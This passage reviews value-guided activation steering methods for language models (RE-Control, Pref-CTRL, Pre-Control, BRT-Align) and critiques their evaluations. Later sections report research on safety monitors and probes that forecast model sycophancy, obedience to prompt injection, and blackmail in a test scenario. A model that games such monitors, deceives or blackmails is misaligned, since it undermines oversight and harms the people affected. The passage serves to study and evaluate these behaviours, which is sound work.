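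Fixed vectors did well on a second task, answering questions from a supplied text that contradicts what the model learned in training. With Llama-3-8B, vectors applied only to the prompt raised the share of answers containing the correct response from 59.4 to 82.5 percent, while DPO reached 88.9 percent. A vector trained on preference pairs would probably be a stronger baseline than the static steering in Kong and colleagues' tests. RE-Control would have to beat it to show that adjusting the steering at every token is worth the extra computation.

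## Experiments that change what the value function is trained on

RE-Control's value function learns about human preferences only indirectly, through the reward model's scores. Ashrafi and colleagues designed Pref-CTRL to use the preferences directly. They kept RE-Control's three-layer network and its gradient ascent at every token, and changed only the value function's training loss.

### Adding preference pairs to the loss

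For each training prompt, the base model reads the dataset's preferred and rejected answers, and Pref-CTRL saves their hidden states alongside those of the base model's own answer. The loss has three terms with equal weight:

L = L_regression + L_margin + L_closeness

L_margin = −log σ(V(s_pref) − V(s_rej))

L_closeness = (V(s_gen) − V(s_pref))²

L_regression is the squared-error loss from RE-Control. The other two terms use only the last state of each answer: s_pref for the preferred answer, s_rej for the rejected answer, and s_gen for the base model's own answer.

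The margin loss has the same form as the loss that trains reward models. It could reduce the context problem described in the theory section, where the network learns to recognize high-scoring topics instead of good tokens. The loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so any part of V that depends only on the prompt cancels out, and the network can lower the loss only by distinguishing the good answer from the bad one.

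But the margin loss alone doesn't fix the level of the predicted values. Suppose the base model's answer has a reward of 1. Values of 1 for the preferred answer and −2 for the rejected one give a margin loss of about 0.05, and so do values of 4 and 1. The closeness penalty is 0 in the first case and 9 in the second. The penalty therefore keeps the preferred answer's value on the reward scale, so the network widens the gap mainly by lowering the rejected answer's value.

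The penalty pulls the values of the base model's answer and the preferred answer together even when one is much better, so it is often wrong as a forecast of quality. Ashrafi and colleagues include it to prevent over-optimization, and it is better understood as a regularizer.

The preference pairs also provide no direct training signal for unfinished answers. Steering relies on V from the first token, but the margin loss applies only at the last token, and RE-Control's regression passes values back to earlier tokens only along the base model's own answers. Training on a preference pair can therefore change the network's earlier predictions only because all predictions share the same weights.

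### The ablation depends on the judge

Ashrafi and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B and Hermes3-8B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1, on 1,000 prompts from each dataset. Three judge models compared each method's answers with the dataset's preferred answers: Llama-3.3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. These are the win rates in percent and the average UltraRM rewards on SHP with Vicuna:

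| Training loss | Llama judge | DeepSeek judge | GPT-5.1 judge | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Control (regression only) | 66.8 | 66.7 | 53.5 | −2.652 |
| With margin | 72.2 | 67.6 | 50.2 | −2.612 |
| With closeness penalty | 68.1 | 64.6 | 51.7 | −2.884 |
| With both (Pref-CTRL) | 73.5 | 70.0 | 53.7 | −2.454 |

Under the Llama judge, the full loss gains 6.7 points over RE-Control, mostly from the margin. Under GPT-5.1, it gains 0.2 points, and the margin alone loses 3.3. All three judges had the same instructions and rated the same prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the difference. The agreement between the other two judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because both are Llama models of the same size.

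The 6.7-point gain is the largest in the paper. Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in all twelve comparisons (four combinations of dataset and base model, each with three judges), but the median gain was about half a point. Using the margin loss without the closeness penalty raised the win rate in six comparisons and lowered it in six, and the average change was almost zero. Ashrafi and colleagues attribute this version's failures to over-optimization. A simpler explanation is that the margin loss constrains only the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, while the regression ties the scores of the base model's answers to the reward scale, and one small network has to fit both.

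Using the closeness penalty without the margin lowered the average reward. This makes sense because the penalty alone mostly trains the network to give the answer people preferred the same score that the base model's own answer received.

Ashrafi and colleagues mark eleven of Pref-CTRL's twelve gains as statistically significant in a paired bootstrap test, which resamples the prompts to see how often a gain persists. Three of those eleven gains are only 0.2 points, or two extra wins in 1,000. Even if the methods differed only on those two prompts, both prompts would favour the same method half the time by chance, so a test on win counts could not have found these gains significant. The test may have used the judges' 1-to-10 scores instead.

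Part of Pref-CTRL's improvement could also come from extra training data or larger edits. Pref-CTRL trains on three answers per prompt, while RE-Control trains on one. Two of the three come from the dataset, and the base model might never have produced them. Scoring those two answers with UltraRM and adding them to RE-Control's ordinary regression would show whether the preference loss helps beyond the extra data. Both methods also used the same step size and number of updates, so if the margin loss makes V steeper, Pref-CTRL would have made larger edits. Ashrafi and colleagues don't report the size of the edits, the drift from the base model, or results for the unsteered model.

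The experiment suggests that reward scores for the base model's own answers leave out something useful. Average reward rose by 0.05 to 0.20 in all four settings, and Pref-CTRL kept a lead of about two points on unfamiliar datasets. But the experiment doesn't establish that human preference is what the scores leave out.

### Comparisons with DPO and best-of-N

For the comparison with DPO, Ashrafi and colleagues fine-tuned both base models with rank-8 LoRA matrices for 10,000 steps, as Kong and colleagues did, but with a learning rate five times as high. The table gives win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-5.1.

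| Setting | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | 53.5 | 53.7 | 56.3 |
| SHP, Hermes3-8B | 60.9 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | 73.3 | 74.6 | 81.2 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes3-8B | 73.1 | 73.6 | 75.8 |

DPO's lead over Pref-CTRL is larger than Pref-CTRL's lead over RE-Control in every row. Across all three judges, DPO won ten of the twelve comparisons with Pref-CTRL. Pref-CTRL won on SHP with Vicuna under the Llama judge, with 73.5 percent against DPO's 71.8, and on HH-RLHF with Hermes3 under the DeepSeek judge, by 5.6 points. It is therefore generous to conclude that Pref-CTRL "matches" DPO, particularly since the DPO fine-tuning was light.

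The methods rank differently by average reward than by win rate. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, DPO had the lowest average reward of all the methods (−5.591, against −5.288 for Pref-CTRL), but every judge gave it the highest win rate. A small rise in UltraRM's score is therefore weak evidence that a new training loss has improved the answers.

Ashrafi and colleagues also compared Pref-CTRL with best-of-N and with CAST (conditional activation steering), which adds a fixed vector only when the prompt's hidden state meets a condition. They used Hermes3 on HH-RLHF.

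| Method | Llama judge (%) | DeepSeek judge (%) | GPT-5.1 judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 85.3 | 78.9 | 72.1 |
| CAST | 86.0 | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| Pref-CTRL | 85.7 | 84.3 | 73.6 |

Neither the paper nor the instructions that Ashrafi and colleagues published with their code give the value of N used for best-of-N. This value matters a great deal because best-of-2 takes about as much compute as steering, while best-of-64 takes far more. Under GPT-5.1, Pref-CTRL's 1.5-point lead over best-of-N and its 1.1-point deficit to CAST are both well within sampling error. This test therefore gives no clear reason to prefer an intervention that changes at every token over a fixed vector applied to the right prompts.

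### Passing the reward back faster with TD(λ)

In Pre-Control, Zhang and colleagues brought the final reward into every training target, not just the last. They used TD(λ), a standard method in reinforcement learning:

G_t = (1 − λ) Σ λ^(n−1) V(s_{t+n}) + λ^(T−t−1) r

The sum runs over all later states, from n = 1 to T − t − 1, where T is the step just after the last state. The reward r is the score of the finished answer. This λ lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the penalty weight in RE-Control's objective. The target is a weighted average of the later predictions and the reward, since their weights add up to one.

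In the earlier example, an answer has three saved states, a reward of 1 and predictions of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. RE-Control's targets are 0.6, 0.5 and 1. With Pre-Control's setting of λ = 0.9, the second target is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95, and the first is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.915. The third is still 1, so the reward now directly affects the targets for all three states instead of only the last.

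With λ = 0, the targets are exactly RE-Control's. With λ = 1, the target at every token is the final reward, as in one of Mudgal and colleagues' two training methods. Intermediate values balance errors in the network's own predictions against noise in individual outcomes.

With λ = 0.9, the weight on the reward halves about every seven tokens going back from the end of the answer, falling to about half a percent fifty tokens before the end. Pre-Control's answers could run to 512 tokens on one dataset and 1,024 on the other, so the training targets for early tokens in a long answer still come almost entirely from the network's own predictions. Pre-Control still improves on RE-Control by using predictions from about ten tokens ahead on average, instead of one.

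Zhang and colleagues don't test the effect of TD(λ) separately. Their RE-Control baseline has the same network architecture as Pre-Control but differs in both its training targets and its steering rule. To isolate the effect of TD(λ), they would have needed to train value functions with several values of λ and steer with the same rule each time. Without that test, we can't determine from Pre-Control's results how much worse RE-Control performs because of its next-token targets.

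### Steering to a target score

Pre-Control's other change is to aim for a chosen score instead of the highest one. A user might want an answer that is helpful but only moderately complex, or an email that is slightly formal. Zhang and colleagues rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 and minimize the squared distance between the predicted score and a target τ:

o_t ← o_t − α ∇(V(o_t) − τ)²

The gradient of the square is 2(V(o_t) − τ)∇V(o_t), so the push is proportional to the prediction's distance from the target τ. The push changes direction if the prediction is above the target and is zero when the prediction equals it.

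In the worked example from the section on RE-Control, the hidden state starts at (1, 1) with a predicted reward of 0, and twenty updates raise the prediction to an impossible 3. With τ = 0.5 and the same step size of 0.5, Pre-Control's first three updates raise the prediction to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375. The hidden state approaches (0.5, 1.5) and never passes it, however many updates follow.

Pre-Control therefore stops once the prediction has stayed within 0.0001 of the target for ten updates, rather than after a fixed number of updates. Its success rate stayed between 6.5 and 7.0 percent when Zhang and colleagues varied α from 0.001 to 0.1. With a target at the top of the scale, the controller could still exploit errors in V, but it can't push the prediction far beyond the scale as RE-Control can.

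A correct prediction doesn't guarantee an answer with the target score. The stated goal is to minimize the average of (R − τ)², where R is the score of the finished answer, and this splits into two parts:

E[(R − τ)²] = (E[R] − τ)² + Var(R)

The value function predicts only the average score E[R], so steering corrects only the gap between that average and the target, not the spread of individual scores. Suppose the base model's answers score 2 half the time and 4 half the time, and the target is 3. The average is already 3, so a controller using an exact value function has nothing to correct, even though no answer scores 3.

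To control several attributes, the value function has one output V_i for each attribute, and the update becomes

o_t ← o_t − α ∇ Σ_i w_i (V_i(o_t) − τ_i)²

with a target τ_i and a weight w_i for each. Zhang and colleagues set every weight to 1. When two attributes pull the hidden state in opposite directions, the one further from its target has the stronger pull if their gradients are of similar size.

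### How often Pre-Control reaches the target

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini on two datasets with ratings from 0 to 4 on five attributes each. HelpSteer2 covers helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Code-UltraFeedback covers qualities of programming answers such as style, explanation and readability. The reward model ArmoRM supplied the training scores and graded the results.

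An answer succeeds if it matches all five target scores exactly. The success rate covers only prompts whose unsteered answer missed the target. The distance is the sum of the absolute errors over the five attributes.

Among the baselines is MAT-Steer, which Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*. It learns one fixed vector θ_i per attribute and a gate between 0 and 1 that decides how much of the vector to add to a given hidden state a:

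a + Σ_i σ(w_i · a + b_i) θ_i

Training makes the edited hidden states of bad answers resemble those of good ones. Extra penalties keep the gates nearly closed on good answers. They also keep the vectors at right angles to one another, so improving one attribute interferes less with the rest. The method uses no value function. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored its answers above those of a DPO-trained model 63 percent of the time.

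Each cell gives the success rate in percent, followed by the distance to the target. The unsteered column gives only the distance.

| Target | Base model | Unsteered | Prompting | Static steering | MAT-Steer | RE-Control | Pre-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2: 4,4,4,2,2 | Llama | 2.19 | 5.4 / 2.17 | 3.8 / 3.02 | 5.2 / 2.22 | 5.4 / 2.16 | 8.0 / 2.16 |
| HelpSteer2: 4,4,4,2,2 | Phi | 2.46 | 5.2 / 2.42 | 2.6 / 3.63 | 5.5 / 2.46 | 5.7 / 2.51 | 8.3 / 2.41 |
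| HelpSteer2: 3,3,3,2,2 | Llama | 2.76 | 2.5 / 2.73 | 5.5 / 2.69 | 5.8 / 2.57 | 2.3 / 2.72 | 6.6 / 2.63 |
| HelpSteer2: 3,3,3,2,2 | Phi | 2.76 | 5.2 / 2.67 | 4.0 / 2.73 | 8.7 / 2.86 | 5.8 / 2.56 | 9.1 / 2.46 |
| Code: all 3 | Llama | 2.29 | 6.8 / 2.21 | 12.7 / 2.62 | 13.6 / 2.41 | 7.5 / 2.21 | 17.5 / 2.08 |
| Code: all 3 | Phi | 1.57 | 9.5 / 1.47 | 16.5 / 1.55 | 18.9 / 1.43 | 17.3 / 1.43 | 26.2 / 1.42 |
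| Code: all 2 | Llama | 2.95 | 6.1 / 2.85 | 6.8 / 2.83 | 16.7 / 2.59 | 6.6 / 2.78 | 30.7 / 1.95 |
| Code: all 2 | Phi | 3.65 | 2.2 / 3.64 | 4.5 / 3.66 | 8.4 / 2.89 | 6.9 / 3.53 | 22.3 / 2.80 |

Pre-Control had the highest success rate in every row, but on HelpSteer2 it still missed the target more than 90 percent of the time and barely reduced the average distance. The HelpSteer2 test set has only 519 prompts, so Pre-Control's leads of 0.4 to 2.6 points over the best baseline are within sampling error. Its leads on code are larger, at 4 to 14 points. An appendix lists different figures for Phi on code, 24.1 and 24.8 percent, but the ranking is the same. The advertised gain of "up to 5.1×" is over prompting, on code with Llama and a target of 2 for every attribute. The gain over MAT-Steer, the best baseline in that setting, is 1.8×.

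The comparison also favours Pre-Control because most of the baselines cannot target a specific score. Prompts include the target scores, but RE-Control has no rule for stopping at a target. MAT-Steer was trained only to separate scores of 3 or 4 from lower ones, so its training did not distinguish a 3 from a 4. With Llama, RE-Control and prompting have almost identical results on HelpSteer2, including on a measure of repetition where both differ sharply from the unsteered model. That would happen if RE-Control ran with the same prompt and its edits were too small to have much effect. Its step size was 0.001 on HelpSteer2, compared with 0.2 to 1.0 in the work of Kong and colleagues.

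A reranking baseline, which samples several answers and keeps the one whose scores are closest to the target, would have been easy to add. Every unsteered answer in the test missed its target by design, but a second unsteered sample would sometimes hit it. The missing baseline matters most for the pattern 4,4,4,2,2, which was already the most common in Llama's unsteered answers. Pre-Control rarely reached less common patterns, hitting 4,4,4,3,3 with Llama 1.8 percent of the time and 4,3,4,2,3 with Phi 2.2 percent of the time.

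Zhang and colleagues got better results by putting each answer back into the prompt, asking the question again and steering again. After three rounds, Pre-Control had reached the high HelpSteer2 target on nearly 80 prompts. RE-Control and prompting stopped improving after two rounds.

In one printed example, a user asks what a sentence about backup power in a data centre means. The unsteered answer explains every phrase, adds a summary and scores 4,4,4,3,3. With a target of 3,3,3,2,2, Pre-Control gives a two-sentence answer that scores exactly that. The shorter answer may suit a user in a hurry, but the target was also lower for helpfulness and correctness.

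### Searching for trade-offs between attributes

When attributes conflict, usually no single answer is best. One answer dominates another if it scores at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. For example, an answer that scores 4.0 on coherence and 3.0 on complexity dominates one that scores 3.8 and 2.6, but not one that scores 4.6 and 2.2. The Pareto frontier is the set of answers that no other answer dominates.

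Zhang and colleagues use target steering to fill in this frontier. They sample answers from the base model, score them and keep those that no other answer dominates. Between each pair of neighbours on the frontier they place a new target, usually the midpoint. For the neighbours (4.6, 2.2) and (4.0, 3.0), the target would be (4.3, 2.6). They then pick the target furthest from any answer on the frontier, steer a new answer towards it and add the result if no other answer dominates it. They repeat this until the budget runs out. With n initial samples and k steered ones, the search needs n + k answers, whereas a grid over all combinations of attribute settings grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

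The search was tested on coherence and complexity in HelpSteer2. Hypervolume measures the area of score combinations that the frontier dominates, so a higher value is better.

| Method | Hypervolume | Answers on the frontier | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.03 | 29 | not reported |
| Grid search | 7.54 | 45 | 3.3 |
| Pre-Control | 12.66 | 69 | 0.4 |

Precise steering alone probably can't explain the rise in hypervolume. An answer that lands exactly on the midpoint between two neighbours on the frontier adds little area, and the base model's frontier already had 29 points. To add this much area, many steered answers must have scored well beyond their targets. Zhang and colleagues also found that the scores for both attributes rose together after steering. The search therefore found answers that ArmoRM rates higher on both attributes, which is useful if ArmoRM is right about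 them. But this is stronger evidence that steering raises scores in general than that it hits its targets accurately.

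## Tests of what the value functions predict

Value-guided steering works only if the value function accurately predicts how an answer will end and moving the hidden state along its gradient improves the model's output. When steering fails, a benchmark score doesn't show which of these conditions was not met. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) introduced BRT-Align, whose value function is also used to flag misalignment preemptively, so its predictions can be tested separately from the steering.

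### The worst-case value in BRT-Align

BRT-Align borrows from reachability analysis, which engineers use to keep robots and self-driving cars out of collisions. They define a set of failure states and work out every earlier state that would lead to one. These earlier states form the backward reachable tube (BRT). For a language model, the failures are offensive texts, and the tube contains the partial answers that lead to them.

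A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets decides what is offensive. If it gives the text so far a probability c of being offensive, the safety score is ℓ = 0.5 − c, so a score of 0 or less counts as a failure. RE-Control's value is the average reward of the finished answer. BRT-Align's value is the lowest safety score between now and the end of the answer:

V(z_t) = min ℓ(z_τ), over all τ from t to T

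Here z_t is the hidden state of the latest token at layer 20, and T is the last step. Karnik and Bansal assume that the model always picks the most likely token, which leaves each partial answer with a single continuation and nothing to average over. They train the network with a recursion:

V(z_t) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ min(ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1})), before the last token

V(z_T) = ℓ(z_T), at the last token

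The minimum carries a low score back to earlier tokens, and γ, which they set to 0.99, slowly weakens it on the way. They also trained a simpler version of BRT-Align that uses the final safety score ℓ(z_T) as the target at every token. Suppose an insult at the third token of an answer lowers the score and an apology at the fourth raises it again:

| Token | Safety score so far | Final-score target | Worst-score target, γ = 0.99 |
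|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.189 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.195 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The worst-score target is negative from the first token, while the final-score target never reflects the insult. The factor γ also limits how early a warning can come. If the score stays at 0.4 until an offensive word lowers it to −0.2, the target n tokens earlier is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.99^n, which is negative only in the 40 tokens before the word.

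The monitor flags an answer as soon as V is 0 or less. An operator can then stop the generation or pass it to a person. Alternatively, a filter steers the answer:

u_t = 0, if V(z_t) > α

u_t = the sampled vector ε that gives the highest V(z_t + ε), if V(z_t) ≤ α

BRT-Align draws the candidates ε from a ball of radius R around zero, so it uses no gradient. It leaves most tokens alone, whereas RE-Control edits every token. Karnik and Bansal call the filter least restrictive, which describes how often it acts but not how far it moves the hidden state. For Qwen2-1.5B they chose a radius of 100, although the longest layer-20 hidden state they list for that model has a length of 80.

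### Detection and early warning

Karnik and Bansal trained value functions for five open models on answers to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset about harmful content. They tested the monitors on held-out BeaverTails prompts and on two other collections, RealToxicity and UltraSafety. Both versions of BRT-Align had much higher F1 scores, which penalize missed failures and false alarms together, than RE-Control and SAP. SAP is an earlier method that encloses the safe hidden states within flat boundaries. For Llama2-7B, Karnik and Bansal report the two kinds of error separately:

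| Monitor | Unsafe answers recognized (%) | Safe answers recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | 100.0 | 0.5 |
| RE-Control | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| BRT-Align, worst score | 98.5 | 75.0 |
| BRT-Align, final score | 96.0 | 84.0 |

The worst-score version flags a quarter of safe answers, which produces many false alarms because most answers are safe. This classifier rates about 14 percent of Llama2-7B's unsteered answers to BeaverTails prompts as offensive. At the rates in the table, the worst-score version would raise 139 correct alarms and 215 false ones on 1,000 unsteered answers. Some of the false alarms occur because the test judges an answer only by its final score. In the example above, the answer with the insult and the apology counts as safe, so an early flag on it counts as an error.

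The worst-score version also flags answers sooner. On answers that ended badly, its first flag came after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29 tokens for the final-score version. Karnik and Bansal conclude that it anticipates harmful completions 7 to 10 tokens in advance, but they count tokens from the start of the answer to the first flag, not from the flag to the offensive word. By that measure, a monitor that flagged every answer at its first token would get the best possible result. Their printed examples are better evidence that the monitor anticipates harm. In one, a footballer tells a story about a stranger in a restaurant, and the monitor flags the text before the stranger insults him. They do not measure how often the flag comes before the harmful text, or by how many tokens.

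### Why RE-Control's value function flagged nothing

A monitor that recognizes 0 percent of unsafe answers may have learned nothing, or its threshold may be badly placed. If RE-Control's network predicted 0.1 for every unsafe answer and 0.3 for every safe one, a threshold of 0 would produce the row in the table, and a threshold of 0.2 would make the monitor perfect. AUROC, the usual measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, would distinguish the two cases, but Karnik and Bansal don't report it. It is the probability that the monitor ranks a random unsafe answer as riskier than a random safe one.

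The results rule out the explanation that the hidden states lack the necessary information. The final-score version of BRT-Align uses the same layer as RE-Control and predicts the same quantity, the safety of the finished answer, and it recognized 96 percent of unsafe answers. The main difference is that it trains every token directly on the final score, while RE-Control passes that score back through the network's own predictions, one token at a time. This long chain of estimates, a concern raised earlier, may have kept RE-Control's network from learning to predict anything but the average score. Such a network would flag nothing, because most answers are safe. However, a threshold problem would produce the same result.

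The comparison also gave BRT-Align some advantages. Its worst-score network started from the trained weights of the final-score network, and Karnik and Bansal do not say whether RE-Control's network did too. They trained RE-Control with mostly the same settings as BRT-Align. They also judged RE-Control by a threshold that Kong and colleagues never proposed. Moving RE-Control from the final layer to layer 20 probably did not hurt it, since its F1 scores were low at both layers and lower at the final one.

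RE-Control steers with the value function's gradient, so it doesn't need a threshold. Adding 0.3 to every prediction would ruin the monitor but leave every gradient unchanged. The row of 0 and 100 percent is therefore strong evidence against using this value function as an alarm, but little evidence about whether its gradient points in a useful direction.

### Steering with BRT-Align

Karnik and Bansal then steered the answers to prompts that had produced offensive text without steering. Each cell lists the percentage of these answers that became safe, their coherence with the prompt, and the average seconds per answer. The safety and coherence figures are averages over the three datasets and five training runs.

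| Base model | SAP | RE-Control | BRT-Align, final score | BRT-Align, worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7 / 0.564 / 1.6 | 33.4 / 0.564 / 3.0 | 84.7 / 0.482 / 0.8 | 84.8 / 0.466 / 0.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 19.0 / 0.607 / 1.7 | 48.4 / 0.602 / 5.8 | 70.6 / 0.526 / 0.9 | 73.1 / 0.523 / 0.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6 / 0.550 / 1.9 | 38.0 / 0.558 / 4.1 | 66.5 / 0.452 / 1.1 | 69.4 / 0.416 / 1.2 |
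| Falcon-7B | 29.9 / 0.586 / 2.1 | 16.9 / 0.596 / 3.3 | 28.6 / 0.589 / 0.9 | 54.0 / 0.564 / 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3 / 0.529 / 2.7 | 40.4 / 0.528 / 11.7 | 61.0 / 0.501 / 2.4 | 67.4 / 0.487 / 2.4 |

The worst-score version had the highest safety rate on every model, but it clearly beat the final-score version only on Falcon. BRT-Align's lead over RE-Control therefore comes less from the worst-case definition than from better training and the different way of editing. RE-Control's results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points on Llama2-7B. Some of its value functions for that model apparently had useful gradients, even though none of them recognized unsafe answers.

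RE-Control might also have done better if Karnik and Bansal had searched a wider range of step sizes. They tried sizes up to 10 and selected 10 for Qwen2-1.5B and Llama2-7B. They chose the settings for both methods on the BeaverTails test set, which also contributes to the reported averages.

The safety rates look less impressive on the full set of prompts. About 1.9 percent of gpt-oss-20b's unsteered answers were unsafe. If steering had made two thirds of those safe without changing the others, the share of safe answers would have risen from 98.1 to about 99.4 percent. In the one training run for which Karnik and Bansal report this figure, it rose to 98.3 percent. RE-Control and SAP made 40 percent of the unsafe answers safe, yet the overall share of safe answers fell to 98.0 percent. Apparently almost any disturbance makes some offensive answers safe and some safe answers offensive, and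 a test restricted to offensive answers measures only the first change. The benefit is clearer on Qwen2-1.5B, where 96.8 percent of all answers were safe under BRT-Align, 93.2 percent under RE-Control and 92.0 percent without steering.

The same tweet classifier supplies the training targets, the monitor's labels and the final safety rate, so nonsense can count as safe if it is inoffensive. One steered Llama2-7B answer asks how you would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm". The lower coherence scores also suggest that some steered answers are nonsense, although coherence inevitably drops somewhat when the prompt is offensive and the answer moves away from it.

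Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, combine an alarm with gradients. They train a function b that should be positive for safe hidden states and negative for unsafe ones. When b signals danger, they make the smallest change to the hidden state's movement u, measured from the previous token, that satisfies

∇b · u + α b ≥ 0

Tran and colleagues report that using a classifier's gradient to steer models away from harmful answers substantially reduced the success of ten kinds of attack on four model families. But the mathematical guarantee covers only the learned function b, so, as they acknowledge, it extends to safety only if b captures the intended property.

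### Probes that forecast behaviour

Offensive wording often builds up gradually, so a monitor can succeed by detecting that the text is already turning hostile. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and the behaviour of interest, such as agreeing with a user who is in the wrong, may appear only at the end.

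Their training data are much richer than RE-Control's, which contain only one answer per prompt. They split each response into sentences and, after each sentence, sample at least ten new completions from the model. The fraction of completions that show the behaviour directly estimates the value function for a reward of 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. They then train a linear probe to predict this fraction from the hidden state at the end of the sentence.

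Across four models and six behaviours, the probes were 64 to 91 percent accurate at predicting whether the behaviour was more likely than not to occur. Accuracy exceeded 70 percent in 20 of the 24 combinations. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already happened, did much worse on the early parts of the reasoning and caught up only near the end. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that a model has different representations of what it has done and what it is likely to do. Many steering vectors come from finished answers, so they may represent what the model has done rather than what it is likely to do.

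These accuracies alone don't prove that the probes use information from the reasoning. For some prompts, a model behaved the same way in all ten sampled responses. A probe could predict those outcomes just from the kind of prompt.

The steering experiment provides better evidence. At each step, the model writes ten candidate sentences, and the probe picks the one that makes the behaviour most or least likely. All ten follow the same text, so a probe that responded only to the prompt could not rank them. Yet the probe's choices had a large effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B sided with users who were in the wrong 70 percent of the time without steering, 94 percent when the probe selected for this behaviour and 14 percent when it selected against it. The effects were weakest on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in its input. Qwen3-14B did this 79 percent of the time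 without steering, 88 percent when the probe selected for it and 73 percent when it selected against it.

Kortukov and colleagues compared choosing sentences with adding a fixed vector to the hidden states. On the DeepSeek model, the fixed vector made the text less natural, measured by perplexity, in 9 of 12 cases, while choosing sentences did so in only one. On gpt-oss-20b, the fixed vector worked better for three behaviours and broke almost every answer for the other three. The experiment shows that a good forecast can be used to select good text. But the vector came from finished answers, not from the forecasting probe, so the experiment doesn't test whether pushing the hidden state towards a better forecast, as RE-Control does, would work.

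### Forecasts that only recognize the situation

*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, ICML 2026) reports three negative results on whether internal signals can identify a harmful action before a model takes it.

One direction perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from its original version, but it crossed its alarm threshold in none of the 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe text. As with RE-Control's monitor, a threshold from one comparison may not suit another. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes identified the subject of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. The best forecast of the model's behaviour had an AUROC of 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one subject and testing on another brought no improvement over guessing in five of six cases.

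The remaining test used emotion-related directions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. Two versions of the scenario that began identically necessarily had indistinguishable hidden states until their inputs first differed, so no probe can predict an outcome that depends on information still to come. Steering along the emotion directions changed the model's behaviour, but results from directions for unrelated concepts, such as cats and the weather, weakened the case that emotion was responsible.

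*The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a probe with an almost perfect AUROC of 0.998 on attacks against an agent that operates a computer. The labels recorded only whether a visible overlay was present, so the score was not evidence that the model had recognized malicious instructions.

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports more encouraging results. Its probes predicted an agent's failure on a simulated household task three steps in advance with an AUROC of 0.989, far above a baseline that used only the agent's behaviour. Because longer runs are more likely to fail, the probes were also tested after all linear information about the number of steps taken was removed, and they still reached at least 0.939. So hidden states can contain real information about future outcomes, but a high score shows this only after a comparison with simpler cues.

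RE-Control's value function could predict rewards well from the prompt alone, because some questions tend to get better answers than others. A direct test to rule this out would sample several continuations of the same partial answer and check whether the value function ranks them correctly.

### Value that a model represents but does not use

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons between alternatives for three language models acting as agents in two environments. In Grid, the agent crosses a five-by-five map and discovers obstacles as it goes. The value of a move is the negative of the remaining distance to the goal on the map known so far. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times and averaging the final rewards.

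Linear probes could read these values from the hidden states, including in cases where the model then chose a worse action:

| Environment and model | Model wrong, probe right (%) | Model right, probe wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3 | 1.8 |
| Grid, gpt-oss-20b | 37.5 | 0.1 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2 | 0.2 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| WebShop, gpt-oss-20b | 39.8 | 12.7 |
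| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8 | 9.5 |

The Grid result is more convincing than the WebShop result. The probes also ranked moves correctly where the agent needed a detour around a known obstacle, so they measured more than straight-line distance. In WebShop, counting the words that a product shares with the shopping request already ranked the options well.

Luo and colleagues then tried to make the models act on these values by editing the hidden state along the probe's direction. Edits just large enough to change the probe's output by the desired amount barely affected which action the models chose. Larger edits in the same direction helped at some layers, but not consistently.

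A method they call Natural Value Transport worked better. A probe predicts values from hidden states, whereas this method predicts how hidden states change when values change. For each pair of situations i, let Δv_i be the difference in value and Δh_i the difference in hidden state. The method fits a matrix B that minimizes

Σ w_i ‖Δh_i − B Δv_i‖² + λ‖B‖²

where w_i weights the pairs and λ keeps B small. To change the values by δv, it adds B δv to the hidden state. In Grid, the pairs are copies of the same prompt with one cell marked as free or blocked. In WebShop, they are two products on the same page.

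The difference matters for the same reason Sadeghi and Becker gave in the case of detecting and steering directions. In the earlier example of true and false statements, a probe would learn the direction (1, 1/9), while Natural Value Transport would recover (1, 1), the change that accompanies a change in truth. Its edits shifted the models' preferences more consistently, especially in later layers. Neither random edits of the same length nor edits from a scrambled version of the method reproduced the pattern.

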